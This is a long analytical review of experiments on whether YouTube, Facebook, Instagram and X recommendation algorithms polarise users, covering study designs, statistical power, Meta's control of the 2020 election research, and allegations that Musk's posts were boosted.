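The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole effect directly. Participants watched fixed sequences of videos on the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or grew more extreme. The increase made no detectable difference.

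The first video affected moderates' views, which is evidence that the null result was not due to the site being too artificial to persuade anyone. Moderates who started with a conservative video ended up more conservative than those who started with a liberal one, by up to two or three times the smallest shift the experiments could detect for recommendations. In the first three experiments, however, this difference was clear only when the later suggestions were slanted, not when they were balanced. Slanted recommendations may therefore help the first video's effect last, although a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other do not establish that the groups differ.

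### Has the burden of proof shifted?

Liu and colleagues argue that the burden of proof for claims about algorithmic polarisation has shifted, but whether they are right depends on which claim is being made.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that one session of slanted recommendations moves ordinary viewers by 0.04 on the index. If an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting such a shift finds nothing, they should lower that estimate to about 17%. Anyone who still believes in large, rapid effects on ordinary viewers now has to explain why several experiments did not consistently find them.

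Someone might think there is a 50% chance that years of personalised recommendations radicalise one viewer in a thousand. These experiments had almost no chance of detecting such an effect, so their results should leave that estimate at about 50%. The experiments also left out personalisation. For ethical reasons the researchers avoided subjects such as white nationalism, and a modest change of opinion on the minimum wage is rather different from Caleb Cain's radicalisation.

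Even for ordinary opinions, a "limited" effect could fall within a fairly wide range of sizes. If scores on the index have a standard deviation of about 0.25 (a plausible figure for such a scale), the smallest detectable shifts were 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations, at least four times the largest effect in Facebook's emotion experiment. The data therefore rule out mass changes of opinion within half an hour much more firmly than small shifts.

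### Before 2019, slow effects and the vulnerable few

Critics of YouTube have three good replies to this evidence. One is that nearly all of it dates from after YouTube changed its recommendation system. In 2019 the company announced that it would recommend less "borderline" content, meaning content that came close to breaking its rules. It later claimed that watch time from recommendations of such content had fallen by 50%, and by 70% when the content came from channels that users did not subscribe to. Chen and colleagues note that nobody has independently checked these figures. If they are right, people had previously spent two to three times as long watching borderline videos that YouTube recommended. In that case, Tufekci may have described a real effect on exposure that had shrunk by the time researchers studied it with better methods. Some of the subscribers in the 2020 data may also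 have found their channels through the old recommendations.

Outsiders cannot rebuild the old system, as Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out. Liu and colleagues tried to get around this by making their recommendations more slanted than YouTube's own, which helps with the question of slant but not with the white nationalist material at the centre of the accusation. YouTube presumably compared users with and without the change before announcing those percentages. If it kept the records, it could let researchers examine what each group saw and watched.

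Another reply is that short experiments miss slow effects. A shift of 0.005 per session would be too small to detect in any of Liu and colleagues' four experiments, but if none of it faded, it would add up to 0.25 over 50 sessions, a quarter of the index's range. Some of it probably would fade, as the effects of early campaign contact did before election day. The first two experiments included a follow-up survey a week later, which could have shown whether small effects lasted or grew, but the researchers did not analyse it because they had found no substantial effect in the earlier survey.

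Longer studies are feasible. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which Haroon's team nudged the recommendations of more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users towards balanced news. The users watched more of it, but their attitudes did not detectably change. This test is more realistic, although it pushed people towards balance rather than extremes.

Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics ...*, surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again in August 2022 about their willingness to support illegal or violent action for their views, and obtained their YouTube histories for the year between. The 52 people in the viewing data who had become more extreme watched videos with 6.8% more angry language and 13% more grievance language than the 286 whose views had stayed about the same.

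The change over time does not fit the radicalisation story, although this finding seems to support it. Angry language in the first group's videos fell by more than a quarter over the year, while it rose by 11% in the other group's. A rabbit hole should have produced the opposite pattern. The classification is also unreliable, because each person answered questions on two issues and the researchers used whichever showed the larger move towards extremism. Under this rule, random variation in people's answers would make some of them look more extreme even if nobody had changed. The study did not separate recommended videos from those people found for themselves, so it cannot show what the recommender did.

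The hardest reply to test is that slanted recommendations affect only a few vulnerable viewers. Suppose they moved one person in a thousand from one end of Liu and colleagues' index to the other and had no effect on anyone else. The average would change by 0.001, a twentieth of the smallest shift that any of the experiments could reliably detect. That rate would amount to about six of the 6,044 participants, but 250,000 people among 250 million users.

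An experiment on whether extremist recommendations change attitudes would be more efficient if it recruited people who already hold resentful views instead of a larger general sample. It could remove extremist recommendations from the feeds of half of them, since adding such recommendations would be unethical. If this changed attitudes by 0.1 standard deviations, the experiment would need about 1,600 people in each half, by Lehr's rule. Recruiting that many would be difficult, because when Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people selected for high resentment, only 97 agreed to install the browser extension. YouTube could run the experiment without recruiting anyone, but if it didn't get users' consent, it would repeat what made Facebook's emotion study a scandal.

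## The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta let a group of academics change what real users saw on Facebook and Instagram, which outside researchers could not do on YouTube. Their experiments included the one that removed political advertisements. Others put posts in chronological order, hid reshared posts, cut back posts from sources that shared a user's politics, or paid people to stay off the platforms. The changes to the feeds greatly altered what people saw but had no detectable effect on how polarised they were. Meta and some newspapers then made a much broader claim, that Facebook's algorithms do not polarise people.

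### Who controlled the research

Researchers at Meta started the project by approaching Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who chose 15 more academics. According to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), the academics proposed and selected the research questions and designs, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons. The lead academics had the final say over the text, and Meta could not block publication. The academics took no pay from Meta for the work and registered their analysis plans before the data became available. Participants gave explicit consent and an outside ethics board approved the study, so the project avoided the two main complaints about the emotional contagion study.

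Meta still controlled the data. It gave the academics platform-wide figures only as aggregates. It also handled the data on individuals, according to Savchuk (2023) in *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*. Two of the academics who helped lead feed experiments, Brendan Nyhan and Jennifer Pan, received direct research funding from Meta, according to the disclosures for the advertising study by Allcott and colleagues.

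Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison followed the project throughout as an independent observer. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), he thought the studies were rigorous and carefully checked, but wrote that Meta had "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers". His most specific criticism, which appears in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, was that Meta's researchers expected the feed experiments to show no big effects and pushed to finish those papers first.

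The order of publication could not bias any single experiment's result, but it meant that the public first heard about changes that Meta expected to have little effect. Science and Nature published the first four papers in July 2023. Meta said there would be 16, and Iyer's list, updated in May 2025, contained six. Wagner concluded, in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Facebook's Algorithm Is 'Influential' but Doesn't Necessarily Change Beliefs, Researchers Say*, that the project was not a model for future research, because it needed Meta's participation and Meta held all the data.

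### A feed in chronological order

Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes ...*, reported the experiment that came closest to testing the popular accusation. From September 24 to December 23, 2020, a random subset of consenting American Facebook and Instagram users saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual ranked feed.

Meta recruited participants through invitations at the top of their feeds, and tens of thousands took part across the project. They were unusually heavy users. On Facebook, participants who saw the ranked feed spent 73% more time each day than the average monthly user, and those who got the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological feed therefore cut time on Facebook by about 21% (1.37/1.73 = 0.79). Iyer's primer puts the cut at 73%, apparently a misreading of the first figure.

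The mix of content in the feeds also changed. The NYU Center reports the changes in relative terms, and the last column below applies them to the original shares.

| Type of content | Share of the ranked feed | Relative change | Share of the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 15.6% |
| Facebook, untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 4.4% |
| Facebook, uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.8% |
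| Instagram, political | 5.3% | +4.8% | 5.6% |
| Instagram, untrustworthy sources | 1.3% | +22.1% | 1.6% |
| Instagram, uncivil | 1.6% | no decrease | – |

Critics of engagement ranking were right about incivility on Facebook, where the share of uncivil content was about 75% higher in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. But any who expected a chronological feed to contain less misinformation were wrong, at least in those months. One reason, according to a commentary in Tech Policy Press, may be that a chronological feed includes posts from every group and page the user follows and doesn't penalize accounts that post constantly to get attention.

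None of this detectably changed people's politics. The two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel about their own political side than about the other) or in how polarised their views on issues were. Cunningham, a former Facebook economist, puts the effect on affective polarisation below 0.03 standard deviations in each of the project's three feed experiments in the review *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*

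That is about the smallest effect these experiments could detect. Eckles (2023), in *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, notes that the standard errors for survey outcomes were 0.01 s.d. or more, which implies a minimum detectable effect of at least 0.028 s.d. Before the results came out, Eckles predicted effects no larger than 0.02 and "severe power problems".

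Among the participants themselves, the chronological feed lowered knowledge of recent news by 0.035 s.d. (95% confidence interval 0.008 to 0.061). The effect was not significant when the researchers weighted the estimates to represent all American users, but those estimates are less precise.

The null result on polarisation means the two feeds left people about equally polarised, but both could still have polarised them. The chronological feed had more political and untrustworthy content, which might make people more hostile, and fewer uncivil posts, which might make them less hostile. People also spent less time reading it. These effects could have cancelled out.

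### Reshares, like-minded sources and staying away

Guess, Pan and Neil Malhotra also led an experiment that removed every reshared post from participants' Facebook feeds for three months. This cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. But reshares had carried even more news from trustworthy sources, and participants ended up knowing less about the news. Eckles gives an interval of −0.005 to +0.030 s.d. for the effect on affective polarisation, so removing reshares might have slightly increased polarisation but almost certainly did not reduce it by much.

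Another experiment tested the echo chamber theory, which holds that people become more extreme because they mostly hear from their own side. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, first measured how much of what users saw came from their own side. The median American user got 50.4% of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics and 14.7% from the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters from their own side.

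Facebook then left the feeds of some of the 23,377 participants unchanged and moved posts from like-minded sources lower in the feeds of the others. Posts from like-minded sources made up 53.7% of what the control group saw and 36.2% of what the treatment group saw. Most of the posts that replaced them came from sources with no clear leaning, so the share from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%. People in the treatment group were also more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw.

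Seven of the eight main attitude measures moved by 0.03 s.d. or less. The smallest detectable effect on affective polarisation was 0.019, about half of what Lehr's rule gives for a sample of this size, probably because the researchers had surveyed everyone beforehand and could adjust for their earlier answers. The eighth measure, how consistently people's votes and opinions of candidates matched their ideology, rose by 0.056 s.d. This is the opposite of what the echo chamber theory predicts, but it was not significant once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes. None of the 272 subgroup tests was significant either.

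The experiment was less sensitive to changes in votes. Nyhan and colleagues had calculated that a sample of about this size could reliably detect a shift of 1.6 percentage points, and the margins in the states that decided the 2016 election were less than half that.

In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of whole platforms. They studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. A random 27% received $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election, and the rest received $25 to deactivate them for one week. The incentive cut daily use by about 83% over the five weeks when only the first group was being paid. The researchers scaled up the results to estimate the effect of not using the platform at all.

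Leaving Facebook reduced political participation by 0.167 s.d. and leaving Instagram reduced it by 0.090 s.d., mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. People who left Facebook also knew less about recent news (−0.098 s.d.). Affective polarisation fell by 0.031 s.d. in the Facebook group and 0.030 s.d. in the Instagram group, but neither drop was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes.

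Allcott and colleagues describe the effects on polarisation as close to zero, which is fair by the usual standards for effect sizes. But they cite an estimate that affective polarisation in the United States has grown by 0.021 s.d. a year since 1978. If that estimate is right, five weeks away from Facebook reduced polarisation by about as much as it grows nationally in a year and a half.

The result for votes is also less reassuring than a clear null finding would be. Leaving Facebook lowered Trump's share of the two-party vote by an estimated 1.16 percentage points in the sample. The unadjusted P value was 0.015, but the result narrowly missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. The experiment therefore neither established nor ruled out that Facebook gained Trump about a point among its regular users.

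### Sixty-three emergency changes

The chronological-feed experiment compared a feed sorted by time with the ranking Facebook was using that autumn. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that this was not the ordinary ranking. During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break glass" changes to the feed to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes.

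To estimate the effect of the emergency changes, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset on views of news links and rated over a thousand outlets for reliability. From November 3, 2020, to March 8, 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one (equivalent to the 68.8% increase in the table, which uses the ranked feed as the baseline). Bagchi and colleagues concluded that the emergency changes might account for a considerable part of that difference.

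If they caused the entire 24% drop and were in force throughout the experiment, then without them untrustworthy sources would have made up about 3.4% of the ranked feed (2.6/0.76) instead of 2.6%. That is still less than the 4.4% in the chronological feed, but the gap would shrink from 41% to about 22%. The right correction is probably smaller, because the drop began almost six weeks into a thirteen-week experiment.

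The 24% figure comes from a comparison over time with no control group. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that a surge of false election stories may have inflated it. Their dataset also counts links to news outlets, whereas the experiment counted any post from an account with repeated misinformation reports. Comparing the two experimental groups week by week would be more informative. If the emergency changes produced the gap, it should be small in October and jump in November.

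Science published the criticism with an editorial. The editorial said that the emergency measures may have influenced the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Guess and colleagues replied that the changes limit how far the results generalise but do not invalidate the comparison.

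The comparison is valid because the experiment assigned feeds at random and both groups used Facebook in the same weeks. The differences between the groups are therefore real effects of their feeds. The finding that ranking strongly changes what people see still holds. The finding that the ranked feed contained less untrustworthy content probably does too, though the gap may usually be smaller.

The null result on attitudes is also more reliable than the dispute suggested. The project's first post-election survey opened on November 4, so people who answered it promptly had spent nearly six weeks with the feed as it was before the drop. But Meta has not published the timing of most of the 63 changes, and Cunningham notes that Facebook had already sharply reduced partisan content before the experiments began.

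The paper's broader suggestion, that social media algorithms "may not be the root cause" of rising polarisation, loses the most support, because it concerns algorithms in general and the experiment tested one unusually cautious version of a single algorithm. Malhotra told Savchuk that the results apply only to the algorithms of autumn 2020. Facebook's feed has changed again since then, as *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) documents.

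Bagchi and colleagues also warn that a platform could adjust its algorithm to look better during a study. They do not show that Meta did this, and the unrest after the election is enough to explain the emergency changes. But registering a study's plans in advance does not protect academics if the company can change its algorithm without announcing it.

### Time, habit and other people's feeds

Even a feed experiment without emergency changes would leave most of the accusation against Facebook untested. Three months is short compared with the years over which people form political loyalties, and the surveys came between six and thirteen weeks after the feeds changed. They also came at the end of a bitter presidential campaign, when television, friends and the candidates were competing influences.

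The participants had also used the ranked feed before the experiment, often for many years. If it had already made them more partisan, taking it away for three months would not necessarily reverse that. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) calls this the hysteresis problem and cites a later experiment on X, in which switching the algorithm on had an effect but switching it off did not. Nyhan and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that effects did not vary with how long people had been on Facebook. This is only mildly reassuring, because it cannot show how people with no previous exposure would have responded.

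The hardest limitation to fix is the one Narayanan raised about harm to a whole society, because the experiments changed some users' feeds but not their friends'. Suppose ranking makes people 0.02 s.d. more hostile through the posts they see, and another 0.10 s.d. more hostile because everyone has learned to write the angry posts that get attention. A participant with a chronological feed would still read posts by people who had learned to write that way. The experiment could detect the 0.02 at most, and would miss the 0.10 no matter how many people took part. Milli and colleagues likewise note that the chronological-feed study could not capture changes in what users produce.

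Cunningham guesses that social media's total effect is 10 or 20 times as large as the effects these experiments would measure, allowing for the duration, timing and reach of the changes. An experimental effect just under 0.03 s.d. would then imply a total effect of almost 0.3 to 0.6 s.d. Affective polarisation in the United States has grown by about 1.1 s.d. in 40 years, and social media has existed for roughly half of that time. The experiments are therefore compatible with social media having caused all of the growth since it arrived.

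Cunningham doubts that social media has had a very large effect on polarisation. Polarisation had been rising for 20 years before social media, much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access, and other countries with the same platforms have not seen a similar rise. The multiplier is a rough guess, but these reasons do not depend on it. They are also better evidence than the null results, which would look much the same whether the total effect was zero or 0.3.

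### How the null results grew

In a statement from the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs (2023), Guess said that ranking and resharing substantially shape what people see, but that there was "limited evidence" of effects on attitudes and behaviour off the platform. Stroud and Tucker said they did not know why attitudes had not changed, and listed the experiments' short duration and people's long history with the platforms among the possible reasons.

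Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that the experiments added to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization". The word "alone" makes this nearly impossible to dispute, because hardly anyone believes that Facebook is the only cause. He also said there was little evidence that these features had "meaningful effects" on political attitudes, beliefs or behaviour. Experiments that made small changes to a feed for three months cannot support such a broad claim. Stroud told The Wall Street Journal, in remarks quoted in Just Security's *The Meta Studies*, that the papers did not support all of Meta's claims and that Clegg's comment was "not the statement we would make".

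Some headlines omitted even Clegg's qualifications. Politico's was "New studies: Facebook doesn't make people more partisan", although none of the four papers published by then had tested what happens when people leave Facebook. The Washington Post reported that the findings would probably bolster companies' argument that "algorithms are not the cause of political polarization and upheaval". Klepper (2023), writing for the Associated Press, was more accurate in saying the studies suggested that the problems were "not as simple as tweaking the platforms' software". That is a claim about a remedy. Changing the algorithms for three months could fail to reduce polarization even if the algorithms had helped cause it.

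The researchers were also partly to blame. Nyhan and colleagues discuss most of these limitations at length, and say that adding like-minded content might increase polarisation more than cutting it would reduce it. But their title calls like-minded sources "not polarizing", when they had tested only the effect of showing people about a third fewer of them for three months. The title alone could have led a journalist to write Politico's headline, without reading anything from Meta.

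## X's feed algorithm and political opinion

Most participants in Meta's experiments had been reading ranked feeds for years before researchers changed their feeds. On X, a minority of users had opted out of the ranked feed, so researchers could also test the effect of switching it on for them. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that switching the algorithm on moved people's views on several political issues to the right within seven weeks, while switching it off had no detectable effect on those views.

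### An experiment without X's help

In 2023, X let every user choose between two feeds. "For you" ranked posts and added some from accounts the user did not follow, while "Following" showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. The researchers therefore didn't need X's cooperation. Through the polling company YouGov, they recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds, and paid them $2.50 for keeping to it and answering a second survey. In total, 4,965 people completed the study between July and September 2023, less than a year after Elon Musk bought the company and about a year before he endorsed Donald Trump.

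About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Of those who also ran a browser extension that recorded their settings, 89% were on their assigned feed.

The study had two experiments. In the first, 580 of the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed switched to the algorithmic feed, and the rest kept the chronological one. In the second, 1,841 of the 3,759 people who had been using the algorithmic feed switched to the chronological feed.

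| Answer in the second survey | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed on algorithm | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican issues as a share of policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Investigations of Trump are unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| No positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Switching the algorithm on raised the share of Republican issues, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). It raised opposition to the criminal investigations of Trump by 5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2) and lowered positive views of Zelensky by 7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0). On an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events, people moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). That equals about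 six percentage points on an evenly split question and is six times the largest shift in Facebook's emotion experiment.

The algorithm did not change which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties. The combined estimate for these outcomes was precise, at −0.004 standard deviations. The outcomes did not include votes.

The experiment on switching the algorithm on is better evidence for the direction of the shift than for its size, because the sample was rather small for an effect like this. Gauthier and colleagues set the sample size by their budget rather than by a power calculation. The standard error of 0.043 implies a minimum detectable effect of 0.12 s.d., which is about what they found. If the true effect were 0.08, an experiment like this would produce a significant result slightly less than half the time, and those significant results would average about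 0.12.

### From recommended posts to followed accounts

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm has a lasting effect because it changes whom people follow. It shows users posts by conservative activists, and some users then follow those activists. Those users keep seeing the activists' posts after they switch to the chronological feed.

To find out what the algorithm promotes, the researchers used the browser extension to record the first 100 posts each person would see in either feed.

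| Type of post | Share of the chronological feed | Share of the algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From conservative activists | 8.4% | 11.0% |
| From liberal activists | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The algorithm increased conservative content modestly more than liberal content, and both feeds still contained about twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones. The drop in news content was much larger than this difference. Activists on both sides increased their share of the feed by a similar number of percentage points.

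Among participants who shared their usernames, those who switched the algorithm on followed a larger number of conservative activists than those who stayed on the chronological feed (by 0.18 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.32), but not a larger number of liberal ones. The share of posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was also 9 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5). This is the best evidence for the proposed mechanism, because it shows what these people would have seen if they had switched the algorithm off again.

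Graham, an Australian media researcher, wrote of the results in February 2026 that the new following patterns lasted "even after switching back to the chronological feed", but no group in the experiment switched to the algorithmic feed and then back. The people who switched off the algorithm had been using it before the study began, and they kept following the same kinds of accounts. The algorithm plausibly led them to those accounts originally, but nobody observed this. The experiment also doesn't show that following activists changed anyone's opinions, because reading the ranked feed could have caused both the follows and the changes in opinion.

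The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, and only from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. Yet opinions changed mostly among Republicans and independents. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these users were more receptive to conservative messages, which would explain why a smaller change in exposure could affect them more. They also warn that the sample was too small to compare such subgroups reliably.

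### Testing the asymmetry

A significant result and a non-significant one may not differ from each other, so the asymmetry needs its own test. The signs are easy to get wrong here. If switching off simply reversed the effect of switching on, the index would have moved by −0.124. It moved by +0.017 (P = 0.453), very slightly further in the conservative direction. The gap between the actual result and a full reversal is therefore

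0.017 − (−0.124) = 0.141

The published P values imply standard errors of about 0.043 for the effect of switching the algorithm on and 0.023 for switching it off. Since the two experiments involved different people, the standard error of the gap between the effects is √(0.043² + 0.023²), or 0.049. The gap is 2.9 times its standard error, which gives a P value of about 0.004, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

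Switching the algorithm off had no statistically significant effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.06, so switching it off probably reversed no more than a quarter of the estimated effect of switching it on.

This calculation shows that the two groups responded differently, but not why. Persistence is one explanation. Another is that the groups already differed, since "For you" was the default and the chronological users had chosen something else. The chronological users were slightly older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for serious news. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on such characteristics. But reweighting cannot correct for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, which might affect both the choice of feed and the response to it. The researchers acknowledge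 this, as does Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo who otherwise praised the study, in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026).

The survey answers provide some further evidence of persistence. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on answered much like people who had used it all along (42.5% and 43.3% on Republican priorities, 40.9% and 41.0% on Zelensky), as one would expect if long-term users had gone through the same shift earlier and kept it. Costa asks in *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?* what several years might do if seven weeks can shift opinions. In these data, the effect seems to level off. The comparison is not randomised, though, and the similar averages may be a coincidence.

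A cleaner test would switch the algorithm on for a group of people who use the chronological feed, then switch it off for a random half of them after seven weeks. If their new opinions lasted in both halves, differences between types of user could not explain why.

Persistence may also explain the null results of Meta's chronological-feed experiment, as Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, suggested in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026). It explains the null result on affective polarisation less well, because on X even switching the algorithm on did not change affective polarisation.

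### Moving hostile posts up and down

Another experiment on X did change how people felt about the other party, by targeting hostile posts directly. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension that rearranged the "For you" feed as it loaded (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025). A language model scored each political post on eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence. The extension treated a post as hostile if it had at least four.

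The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. The first three days were a baseline. For the remaining week, the extension pushed hostile posts far down some participants' feeds, which cut their exposure to these posts by 91% compared with a control group. In a parallel experiment, it inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds and raised exposure by 23%.

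Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in American society. While scrolling, the first group also reported about five points less anger and the second about five points more, but neither group's emotions differed detectably from its control group's in the survey afterwards.

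Both main results only just reached statistical significance. They are stronger together, because the two experiments used different people and moved feelings in opposite directions. The total difference of 4.59 degrees is about three times its standard error. Oddly, a 23% increase in exposure had as large an effect as a 91% reduction, but the confidence intervals are wide enough for the true effect of the increase to be much smaller. The researchers surveyed people the day after the experiment, so nobody knows whether the effects lasted.

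This experiment also provides some evidence that participants were unaware of what the extension did. Asked whether it had affected their experience on X, 74% said they had noticed nothing, and others guessed at changes that had not happened. Gauthier and colleagues did not measure whether their participants knew why their views had changed, though Costa writes that the participants changed their views "without necessarily realizing why". Those participants at least knew which feed they were using.

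Piccardi and colleagues tested their own ranking rather than X's. Their results show that the order of posts in a real feed can change how people feel about the opposing party, but not that X's algorithm does so. X's ranking changes many things at once, and more entertainment might offset some of the hostility.

### A tilt that predates Musk

Twitter's algorithm favoured the political right before Musk owned it. In research with Twitter's own staff, Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2022) used a holdout group of about two million randomly chosen users whom the company had kept on a chronological feed. They counted a tweet as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second, according to The Conversation's *Twitter's algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds*. Their measure of amplification was

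amplification = (share of users reached with the algorithm / share reached without it − 1) × 100%

For example, if a party's tweets reached 2% of the holdout group and 3% of users with ranked feeds, the amplification would be 50%.

Huszár and colleagues found that the algorithm amplified politicians of the mainstream right more than those of the mainstream left in six of the seven countries they studied, with Germany the exception. In the United States, it also favoured right-leaning news sources. They found no evidence that it amplified the far left or far right more than moderates.

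Personalisation can strengthen a user's existing leanings, so an overall tilt to the right need not move everyone's feed that way. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* found that for 51 far-left participants, the algorithm amplified far-left accounts they already followed by 22% (95% confidence interval 5% to 43%).

Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, investigated why right-leaning accounts gained reach. They reused data from Milli and colleagues' Twitter study, which recorded the same people's ranked and chronological feeds in February 2023, and balanced the sample to 188 users from each political side. Right-leaning accounts reached more people in the ranked feed, while the New York Times, the Associated Press and the BBC reached fewer. Right-leaning accounts also posted more material that stirred up conflict, and Musk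 had replied to or retweeted them about twice as often as expected by chance.

Once Efstratiou and colleagues adjusted for these and other differences, right-leaning accounts no longer had an advantage over neutral ones. They conclude that the algorithm may have rewarded provocation and attention from Musk rather than conservative politics. But left-leaning accounts still lost reach relative to neutral ones after the adjustment. And if the ranking favoured accounts close to Musk, and he mostly engaged with one side, adjusting for his attention would hide part of any political tilt he had caused. The researchers also stress that their analysis is correlational.

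### Whether the tilt is deliberate

A ranking system, like a spam filter, can favour one side without containing any political rule. Gauthier and colleagues found that liberal news outlets supplied 8.5% of posts in the chronological feed and conservative ones 3.2%. A rule that removed 57% of all news posts, whatever their politics, would cut liberal news by 4.8 percentage points and conservative news by 1.8, which are the reductions the researchers measured. Even if X demoted news only because links take people off the site, the feed would lose much more liberal news than conservative news.

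Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, gave a similar explanation to Science Media Centre Spain. In his account, the algorithm promotes whatever gets the most engagement, which on X in 2023 happened to be more conservative content, and any change in opinion is a by-product. This fits the tilt that Huszár and colleagues found under the previous owners, but it doesn't rule out that Musk later added to that tilt.

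The most direct allegation is that Musk had about 80 engineers boost his own posts in 2023, after one of his Super Bowl tweets did worse than a similar one by President Biden (Graham and Andrejevic, 2024). Musk seemed to confirm it by posting a picture of a woman labelled "Elon's tweets" force-feeding another labelled "Twitter". In Efstratiou and colleagues' data from the same month, Musk's account appeared in the ranked feeds of 179 of 376 users but in the chronological feeds of only 94, which fits the allegation. However, more participants followed Musk's account than any other, and popular accounts tend to do well in a ranked feed. If the allegation is true, the boost was deliberate, but its apparent motive was vanity rather than politics.

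Graham and Andrejevic looked for a second boost in 2024. They compared engagement on Musk's posts with engagement on posts from other prominent political accounts between January 1 and October 25, and found a sharp change around July 13, the day he endorsed Trump.

| Measure | Musk's increase | Other accounts' increase | Musk's increase relative to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 138% | 57% | 52% |
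| Retweets | 238% | 152% | 34% |
| Likes | 186% | 130% | 24% |

The last column divides one growth factor by the other (for views, 2.38/1.57 = 1.52). This ratio would measure a boost only if the figures for Musk's posts would otherwise have grown at the same rate as everyone else's. That assumption is weak, because July 13 was also the day of the assassination attempt on Trump. Musk, who owns the platform, had just entered the campaign, so people had good reason to look at his posts even if nobody had touched the algorithm.

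The comparison between the parties is weaker still. *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024) reports that Republican accounts gained more views than Democratic ones after the endorsement, but that retweets showed no significant partisan difference. Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* criticizes the sample for having only ten accounts and for comparing Democratic politicians with Republican commentators and Donald Trump Jr.

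A test by Fortune (2024) shortly before the election has a different weakness, which is that it did not compare Musk's account with other very popular ones. His posts appeared in the feeds of all 12 test accounts within two sessions, and Fortune took this as support for reports that he was amplifying himself. But he had more than 200 million followers, and a system that showed new users whatever was most popular would probably have produced the same result, so the test is weak evidence of special treatment.

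Graham and Andrejevic wrote cautiously in their technical report that the pattern "may indicate an algorithmic shift", as quoted by The Independent. They also accepted that nobody could be sure without access to the company's systems. But in their article for general readers, they added that, given Musk's record, they would expect him to be "tilting the platform in favour of Trump". His record makes a deliberate boost more plausible than it would be at most companies, but the engagement figures add little to that suspicion.

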